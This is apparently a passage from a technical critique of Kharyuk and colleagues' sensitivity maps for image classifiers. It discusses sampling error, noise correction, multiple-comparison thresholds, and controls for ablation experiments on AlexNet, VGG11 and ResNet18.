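In *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*, Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018) derive the two Sobol formulas for a model whose output contains fresh noise on every run. They warn that even moderate noise can make the uncorrected total indices meaningless.

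The last row of the table matches what Kharyuk and colleagues found for the order of the augmentations: a low first-order index, a low Shapley value and a high total index. Redrawn photographs could therefore explain the result without any real effect of order. Kharyuk and colleagues cite second-order indices, plotted in their code repository, as indirect support for a real effect. Redrawn photographs would not bias these indices, because the estimator multiplies activations from rows that share only two variables, and the photographs in those rows would be independent. But the paper doesn't give the sizes of these indices, and if they are small, interactions among three or more variables would have to make up the rest of the large total index for the effect to be real.

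Redrawn photographs would raise every total index of an activation to at least $r$, so the smallest total index is an upper limit on $r$, apart from sampling error. For example, if sharpening had a total index of 0.02 and order had 0.4, the photographs could explain at most 0.02 of that 0.4. Kharyuk and colleagues published the finished indices, so anyone can check this limit without new forward passes.

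To measure $r$ directly, one can run the rows of $A$ twice. If the program keeps the photographs fixed, both runs give identical activations. Otherwise, half the mean squared difference, divided by the variance, estimates $r$. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko treat this repetition as a change in a virtual input and use it to correct the indices:

$$S_i = \frac{S_i'}{1-r}, \qquad T_i = \frac{T_i' - r}{1-r}.$$

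In their tests on a linear function and the g-function, the corrected estimates had much less bias but varied more from run to run. The correction also assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the inputs, which is false for photographs. Two beagles look much more alike in very dark images than in bright ones, and the effect of rolling an image depends on what is in it. Subtracting $r$ would remove these interactions between augmentation and photograph along with the noise. Numbering the photographs and making the number part of the class variable would preserve the interactions.

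### How errors look on a map

Estimation errors at neighbouring positions are correlated, so they can form a smooth bright patch on a map, which most people would trust more than scattered specks. The same patch can appear in many units of a layer and look like a general property of that layer, and averaging over the units would not remove it. A better test is to compute the map twice from independent samples and see whether the patch appears in both.

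The most striking maps are the least reliable, because choosing units for their high estimates favors those whose sampling error was positive. VGG11's last convolutional checkpoint has 512 units. Suppose their true first-order indices for some augmentation are normally distributed with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0055, and the sampling error is also normal with the same standard deviation. The highest of the 512 estimates would be about 0.044 on average, but that unit's true index would average only about 0.032.

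Kharyuk and colleagues hand-picked the most sensitive units for their experiments on isolated segments, so the whole-network values for those units are probably too high. Choosing units using one half of the samples and reporting their values from the other half avoids this bias.

Near-silent units can produce false values far above any ordinary threshold. Consider an activation that is 1 for one image in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, and an augmentation that affects it only through interactions. With $N = 131{,}072$, about 13 rows of $B$ set it to 1. The estimated first-order index is nearly always close to zero. But if, for one of those rows, the matching row of $A^{(i)}$ also sets it to 1 by chance and the matching row of $A$ doesn't, the estimate jumps to about 0.076, which is 20 standard errors. This happens for about one in 760 such activations. If a tenth of AlexNet's activations were this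 rarely nonzero, the maps for a single augmentation would contain about 27 false peaks.

The coefficient of variation, which Kharyuk and colleagues recorded, can rule out this problem for many activations. An activation with a coefficient of variation $c$ must be non-zero for at least a fraction $1/(1+c^2)$ of the images. If $c$ is below 3, for example, the activation is non-zero for more than 10% of the images. Activations with a very high coefficient should be checked further or left blank on the map.

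Variance describes skewed outputs poorly, so they are hard to interpret even without sampling error. *Comparison of variance-based and moment-independent global sensitivity analysis approaches* (Khorashadi Zadeh, Nossent and colleagues, 2017) applied Sobol indices and PAWN, a method that compares whole distributions, to 26 parameters of the river model SWAT. Both methods identified the same 12 influential parameters but ranked them differently, possibly because the output was skewed.

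### Measuring the noise

Bootstrapping is the usual way to get confidence intervals, but it needs repeated access to all the rows. Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* that this becomes much harder when the data don't fit in memory. Bootstrapping is still practical for a few selected units, because saving 100 activations for every image in AlexNet's Sobol run for set 1 would take less than a gigabyte.

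Independent repeats are a practical way to estimate error across the whole network, because eight runs of 16,384 rows take the same number of forward passes as one run of 131,072. If each run scrambles the Sobol sequence differently, the spread of the eight results estimates the true error, including any reduction from the evenly spaced points, which the bootstrap does not measure. With only eight runs, the estimated standard error is uncertain by about 27%, but that is accurate enough for a map.

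Another approach uses a dummy variable, an invented input that has no effect on the output. Khorashadi Zadeh and colleagues proposed treating a parameter as negligible if its index is below the dummy's. They calculate the dummy's index from the existing samples, since changing the dummy would not change any output. In their formulas, sampling error makes this index slightly different from zero.

*sensobol* (2021), an R package, combines this threshold with bootstrapping. An input counts as influential only if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the dummy's index. In the package's g-function example, the third input has a small but real effect, yet its total index is below the dummy's, so the effect can't be distinguished from estimation error.

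This method would fail with SALib's formulas. Both use the difference $f(A^{(i)}) - f(A)$, which is exactly zero for a dummy, so the threshold would be zero and nearly everything would pass. Shuffling the rows gives a usable threshold for first-order indices. The program multiplies each difference by the value of $f(B)$ from another row chosen at random. The two factors then no longer share $x_i$, so the correct answer is zero, but the noise has its usual size.

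Repeating the shuffle many times shows how large an index can get by chance. *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) applies the same principle to a different sensitivity measure, describing a threshold as a high quantile of the values that would occur if input and output were independent. Shuffled class scores would also show whether noise can produce the high published values for the horizontal flip.

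### Deciding what to show

Even with a correct standard error, the threshold has to account for the number of activations. The table shows how many activations would exceed the threshold by chance for one augmentation with no first-order effect, if the errors were normal and every total index were 0.5.

| Threshold in standard errors | Index in AlexNet | False positives in AlexNet | Index in VGG11 | False positives in VGG11 |
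|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.006 | 4,700 | 0.011 | 35,000 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 280 | 0.017 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 7 | 0.022 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.4 |

Correlated errors don't change these averages, but they make the false positives appear in clusters.

Portone and colleagues faced a similar problem with many inputs instead of many outputs. They tested a model with 1,000 inputs, of which 990 had first-order indices of around 0.0001. With 1,000 samples, noise made the estimated indices add up to far more than 1, the largest sum that true first-order indices can have. They propose filtering out every index too small to distinguish from zero at the given noise level. The noise level falls as the sample grows.

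The best-known warning comes from a 2009 brain imaging study, recounted in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions shown, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for them. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where an uncorrected analysis finds activations that seem to track whether a film review is positive.

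The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. For a 5% chance of any false positive among AlexNet's 205,672 activations, the threshold is 5.03 standard errors, or an index of 0.014. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the $m$ activations from lowest to highest *p*-value, the probability of getting an estimate at least as high by chance. It keeps the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest rank whose *p*-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$. On average, no more than 5% of the activations kept are false positives. This guarantee holds for independent errors and for some kinds of positive correlation.

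A map can then show every position below the threshold in grey and near-silent activations in a separate colour. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a position doesn't respond to blur or had too few samples to detect a response.

These corrections deal only with chance. An untrained network also responds to erasing, and its map could pass every threshold. Kharyuk and colleagues interpret the units' different preferences as specialisation that emerged during learning. That interpretation requires a comparison with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, or with only one block of layers reset. For AlexNet and set 1, this control would take another 2.4 million forward passes for the Sobol indices. Any patch that appears just as strongly in the untrained copy comes from the images, the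 augmentations or the network's architecture rather than from training.

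## Checking the maps by damaging activations

Kharyuk and colleagues damaged activations to test whether those in the real patches on a map affect what the network does. They used the maps to choose which activations to change, ran plain and augmented images through the damaged networks, and recorded the accuracy. Repeating the estimation with fresh samples would show only which patches are noise.

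They reasoned that if a map for blur marks the activations that respond to blur, damage guided by that map should affect blurred images differently from plain ones, and that this difference should be smaller when a map for rotation guides the damage.

### Seventeen masks per map

A *mask* is a set of multipliers, one for each activation. Each map gives 17 masks:

- The raw mask multiplies every activation by its own sensitivity value.
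- The inverted mask multiplies it by one minus that value.
- Fifteen threshold masks change only the most sensitive 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% or 10% of activations at a checkpoint, multiplying them by 0, 0.5 or 1.5.

The masks apply only to the convolutional checkpoints and differ greatly in strength. The eight Shapley values of an activation in augmentation set 1 sum to one, so they average 0.125. If a raw mask multiplied the signal by 0.125 at all five of AlexNet's convolutional checkpoints, about 0.00003 of it would remain. The inverted mask would multiply it by 0.875 each time, leaving about half.

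For each augmentation and each map, Kharyuk and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the accuracies on plain images and those on augmented images. A correlation of 1 means that the masks rank in the same order on both, so the matching map should give a lower correlation than the other maps.

### Where the matching map stands out

Kharyuk and colleagues identify erasing, grayscale, Gaussian blur and hue as the clearest cases. The table compares the matching map with whichever other map gave the lowest correlation.

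| Augmented images | Network | Shapley, matching map | Shapley, lowest other | First-order, matching map | First-order, lowest other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | AlexNet | 0.821 | 0.875 | 0.819 | 0.772 |
| Erasing | VGG11 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.971 |
| Erasing | ResNet18 | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Grayscale | AlexNet | 0.919 | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.963 |
| Grayscale | VGG11 | 0.875 | 0.980 | 0.843 | 0.973 |
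| Grayscale | ResNet18 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.988 | 0.985 |
| Gaussian blur | AlexNet | 0.917 | 0.983 | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| Gaussian blur | VGG11 | 0.968 | 0.934 | 0.880 | 0.971 |
| Gaussian blur | ResNet18 | 0.936 | 0.990 | 0.968 | 0.993 |
| Hue | AlexNet | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.716 | 0.846 |
| Hue | VGG11 | 0.650 | 0.919 | 0.576 | 0.794 |
| Hue | ResNet18 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.968 | 0.985 |

The matching map gives the lowest correlation in 19 of the 24 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about three. The count somewhat overstates how well the maps perform, because these four augmentations are the ones that stood out.

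The results for hue are the most convincing. In VGG11, damaging activations according to the Shapley map for hue gives a correlation of 0.650 on hue-shifted images and 0.750 on images with altered saturation, but 0.973 on rotated images and 1.000 on flipped ones. The map is evidently related to colour, but it is less clear that it is specific to hue, since in AlexNet and VGG11 damage based on the first-order hue maps has a larger effect on images with altered saturation than damage based on the saturation maps.

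Sharpening shows a similar overlap. In AlexNet, the Shapley map for Gaussian blur gives 0.924 on sharpened images, while the map for sharpening gives 0.988. Kharyuk and colleagues point out that both augmentations change the image's sharpness, so this mismatch is rather encouraging.

Maps of total indices mostly fail the test. For erased images, the matching map gives the highest correlation of all eight maps in both AlexNet (0.985) and VGG11 (0.983). Kharyuk and colleagues suggest that total indices are less specific because they include interactions with the other variables. That would explain why no map stands out, but not why the matching map does worst.

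On flipped images, the correlations are close to 1 whichever map guides the damage. This is only weak evidence against the flip maps, because flipping barely changes accuracy. ResNet18's correlations are also close to 1 in most cases. Kharyuk and colleagues attribute this partly to the network's resistance to distortion and partly to their use of overall accuracy, which averages over all classes. They suggest using accuracy per class or tables of which classes the network confuses instead.

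### What the correlations leave out

A rank correlation ignores the size of the damage. Suppose three masks reduce accuracy on plain images to 50%, 40% and 30%, and on blurred images to 40%, 10% and 1%. The masks hurt blurred images more, but they rank in the same order on both sets, so the correlation is 1 and a correct map could fail the test.

The opposite error is also possible, because several of the masks probably leave the network close to the 0.1% accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes, where tiny differences decide the ranking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy loses information near its floor and ceiling, and instead uses the logarithm of the predicted probability, which can change even when the predicted class stays the same.

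With 17 masks, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.00245. The published values mostly differ by multiples of this amount, so the difference between 0.998 and 0.995 amounts to one swap. The gaps for hue in VGG11 are far larger, but several of those for ResNet18 amount to only a few swaps.

When Kharyuk and colleagues clustered the accuracy patterns, those from the same map tended to group together even when the images had different augmentations, especially in ResNet18. They attribute this to the masks having more impact than the augmentations. This is another reason for caution, because the test has to detect a small difference between images despite a much larger effect from the damage.

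### An accidental control

Kharyuk and colleagues do not describe any masks made from random or shuffled maps, so it is hard to know how low a correlation an uninformative map could produce.

The first-order maps for the order of the augmentations are a partial substitute. Order has low first-order indices, so these maps probably contain considerable sampling error, which would make the threshold masks select activations partly at random. The selection is not fully random, because the error is larger for activations with strong interactions.

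In AlexNet, the order map gives correlations of at least 0.956 for every augmentation except erasing. The matching maps for grayscale, rolling, blur and hue all give lower correlations, which supports those maps. For erased images, however, the order map gives 0.772 and the erasing map gives 0.819, so the order map looked more specific to erasing even though it has little information about erasing.

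### Do the sensitive classes appear after damage?

The second test concerns the five classes whose scores are most sensitive to each augmentation, according to the final layer's indices. Kharyuk and colleagues augmented the images, used the map for the same augmentation to select the most sensitive activations, multiplied them by 1.5, and recorded the damaged network's five highest-ranked classes. They expected the damage to push predictions towards the sensitive classes.

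They measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of classes the two lists share divided by the number of distinct classes across both. For two lists of five, one shared class gives 1/9, or 0.11, and three give 3/7, or 0.43. Two random lists of five from 1,000 classes share 0.025 classes on average, for a mean index of about 0.0028.

| Lists from first-order indices | Top 50% amplified | Top 40% | Top 30% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
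|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.0672 | 0.0791 | 0.0883 | 0.1007 | 0.1373 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.0812 | 0.0834 | 0.0872 | 0.0888 | 0.0661 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.0468 | 0.0397 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 | 0.0325 |
| ResNet18, erasing | 0.0024 | 0.0031 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.0053 |
| VGG11, erasing | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

Most of the 180 published values are near or below the chance level, but AlexNet's values for erasing are 24 to 49 times the chance level, and ResNet18's for contrast are 24 to 32 times.

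The chance level assumes that the damaged network predicts all classes equally often, which is doubtful. Under that assumption, the mean for any list would lie between 0.0028 and 0.005, depending on how often the five classes appear together. ResNet18's value for Gaussian blur is 0.0001, so the damaged network must predict the classes on that list less often than others. If it put one particular class among its top five for every image, any list containing that class would score at least 0.11. A single such class could therefore explain ResNet18's result for contrast.

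AlexNet's highest Jaccard index for erasing, 0.137, cannot come from one class alone. If the three screen classes on its list (screen, television and monitor) always appeared together, this value would mean that they were among the top five predictions for about a third of the images.

A simpler explanation for the overlap is that AlexNet might predict "screen" or "television" even without damage, because the images in this test already have a rectangle erased, which resembles a blank screen. The trend in the table fits this explanation, since the overlap grows as the mask amplifies fewer activations, from 0.067 for the top half to 0.137 for the top tenth. Amplifying none would give the undamaged network, but the published table lacks that baseline.

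Even if the damage does not contribute to the result, the result would still suggest that AlexNet's scores for screens respond to erased rectangles, as the first-order indices indicate. It would not show that the convolutional layers' maps mark the activations responsible. ResNet18's list for erasing contains the same three screen classes, but its overlap is at most about twice the chance level.

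Running the erased validation images through the undamaged network would answer the question and take 50,000 forward passes. Kharyuk and colleagues published the damaged networks' top-five predictions and class scores, so anyone can also check whether masks made from other maps produce the same overlap on erased images.

Kharyuk and colleagues conclude that the sensitive classes this test doesn't support seem "also correct", because the objects in many of them have plausible shapes or colours. This reasoning makes it hard to use the test as evidence against a class. It is easy to explain afterwards why a jigsaw puzzle should be sensitive to contrast, and one could probably find explanations for other classes too.

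### Controls of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) shows how much a control can change the interpretation of an ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine two kinds of processing block. Kousar and Zia replaced a block's output with its average and measured the loss of accuracy on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. As a control, they then applied a change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled it among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed.

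In the smallest MambaVision, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% interval for the average difference between the two was −0.044 to 0.016 points, so most of the loss came from disturbing the network at that place rather than from losing the block's information. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention blocks, the same comparison gave differences of up to 4.2 points, so the method can detect an effect of content.

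Sensitivity maps need the same kind of control. Shuffling the map is not quite enough, because the most sensitive activations may also be the largest, and zeroing large activations does more damage. A better control would be to calculate the change the real mask makes to each activation, then shuffle those changes among the units at the same position.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formula for turning such controls into a *p*-value. If $B$ shuffled masks produce $k$ results at least as extreme as the real one, then

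$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

With 19 shuffled versions of a map, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.05. Testing 17 masks per version on 5,000 plain and 5,000 augmented images would take 3.2 million forward passes, somewhat more than AlexNet's Sobol run for set 1.

A significant result would still not show whether the damage is specific to one augmentation. In a network with 144 attention heads, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* selected the five heads whose removal had the largest effect on a task. On new data, removing these heads had a clearly larger effect than removing random selections of heads ($p = 0.001$, 1,000 selections). But the evidence that they mattered more for that task than for unrelated arithmetic was weak ($p = 0.078$), and weaker still in a second run ($p = 0.274$). For the maps, the corresponding comparison is between blurred images and images with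 other augmentations.

A test also needs a *positive control*, a case where the effect should certainly appear. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) removed directions in language models that should directly affect the prediction of a chosen word. The test detected the effect every time in one layer of a small model, but only 7% of the time in one layer of a larger model. A negative result in that layer of the larger model would therefore be very weak evidence that a direction has no effect.

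A positive control for the blur maps could damage the activations that change most when the same photograph is blurred. If even that mask did not stand out on blurred images, a sensitivity map's failure to stand out would not be evidence against it.

### Activations outside their usual range

Damage can also put a network into a state that no image would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states of two activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, even though each value is within its natural range.

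An activation of zero is common after a ReLU, but a mask that sets the most sensitive half of every convolutional checkpoint to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Amplification can also accumulate across layers, so a signal that passes through amplified activations at all five of AlexNet's convolutional checkpoints could grow by a factor of $1.5^5$, or about 7.6. A raw first-order mask can make activations negative where the estimated index is negative, unless the program corrects for this.

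Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, and pernicious if it activates pathways that the network doesn't normally use. In the pernicious case, damage guided by the blur map could have a distinctive effect on blurred images for reasons unrelated to how the intact network handles blur. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this is hard to rule out, since nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Masks that halve activations are milder than the others, so it would help to know whether the results hold for those masks alone.

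### Removing units in combination

Damaging many units at once reveals effects that removing them one at a time would miss. Suppose either of two units is enough for a network to recognise a digit. Removing one changes nothing, so each looks useless, but removing both destroys the ability. The Shapley value gives each unit half the credit, because the first unit added back restores the ability and each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders.

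Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then calculated such values for each unit. When training penalised large weights, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 160 had no effect. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy only to 50%, because more units contributed to recognising the digits.

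They also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, using 1,000 random orders. Removing one expert from an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, although removing all seven other experts in that layer made little difference. The full model solved about 65% of a separate set of school mathematics problems. Removing 70 low-value experts lowered this accuracy by only 14%, but removing the 40 with the highest values reduced it to zero.

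These experiments give stronger evidence that particular units matter than Kharyuk and colleagues' masks do, because the values predict what happens when the units are removed. However, a unit's contribution to accuracy doesn't show what the unit responds to. A unit that responds strongly to blur, for example, may have no influence on the final prediction. Dixit and colleagues also note that their method shows what a unit contributes but not how.

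One could combine the two methods by calculating each unit's contribution to accuracy on plain images and again on blurred ones. If the blur maps help predict behaviour, the units with high values for blur should be the ones whose contribution changes most.

Doing this for single units would take a lot of computation. The Mixtral calculation took almost nine days on one graphics processor. AlexNet has 1,152 units at its convolutional checkpoints, so 1,000 orders with 1,000 images per measurement would take about 1.15 billion forward passes for each kind of image. Dividing the units into ten groups by their sensitivity to blur leaves only 1,024 combinations, which would take about a million passes. Repeating the calculation with ten random groups of the same sizes would show whether grouping by sensitivity matters.
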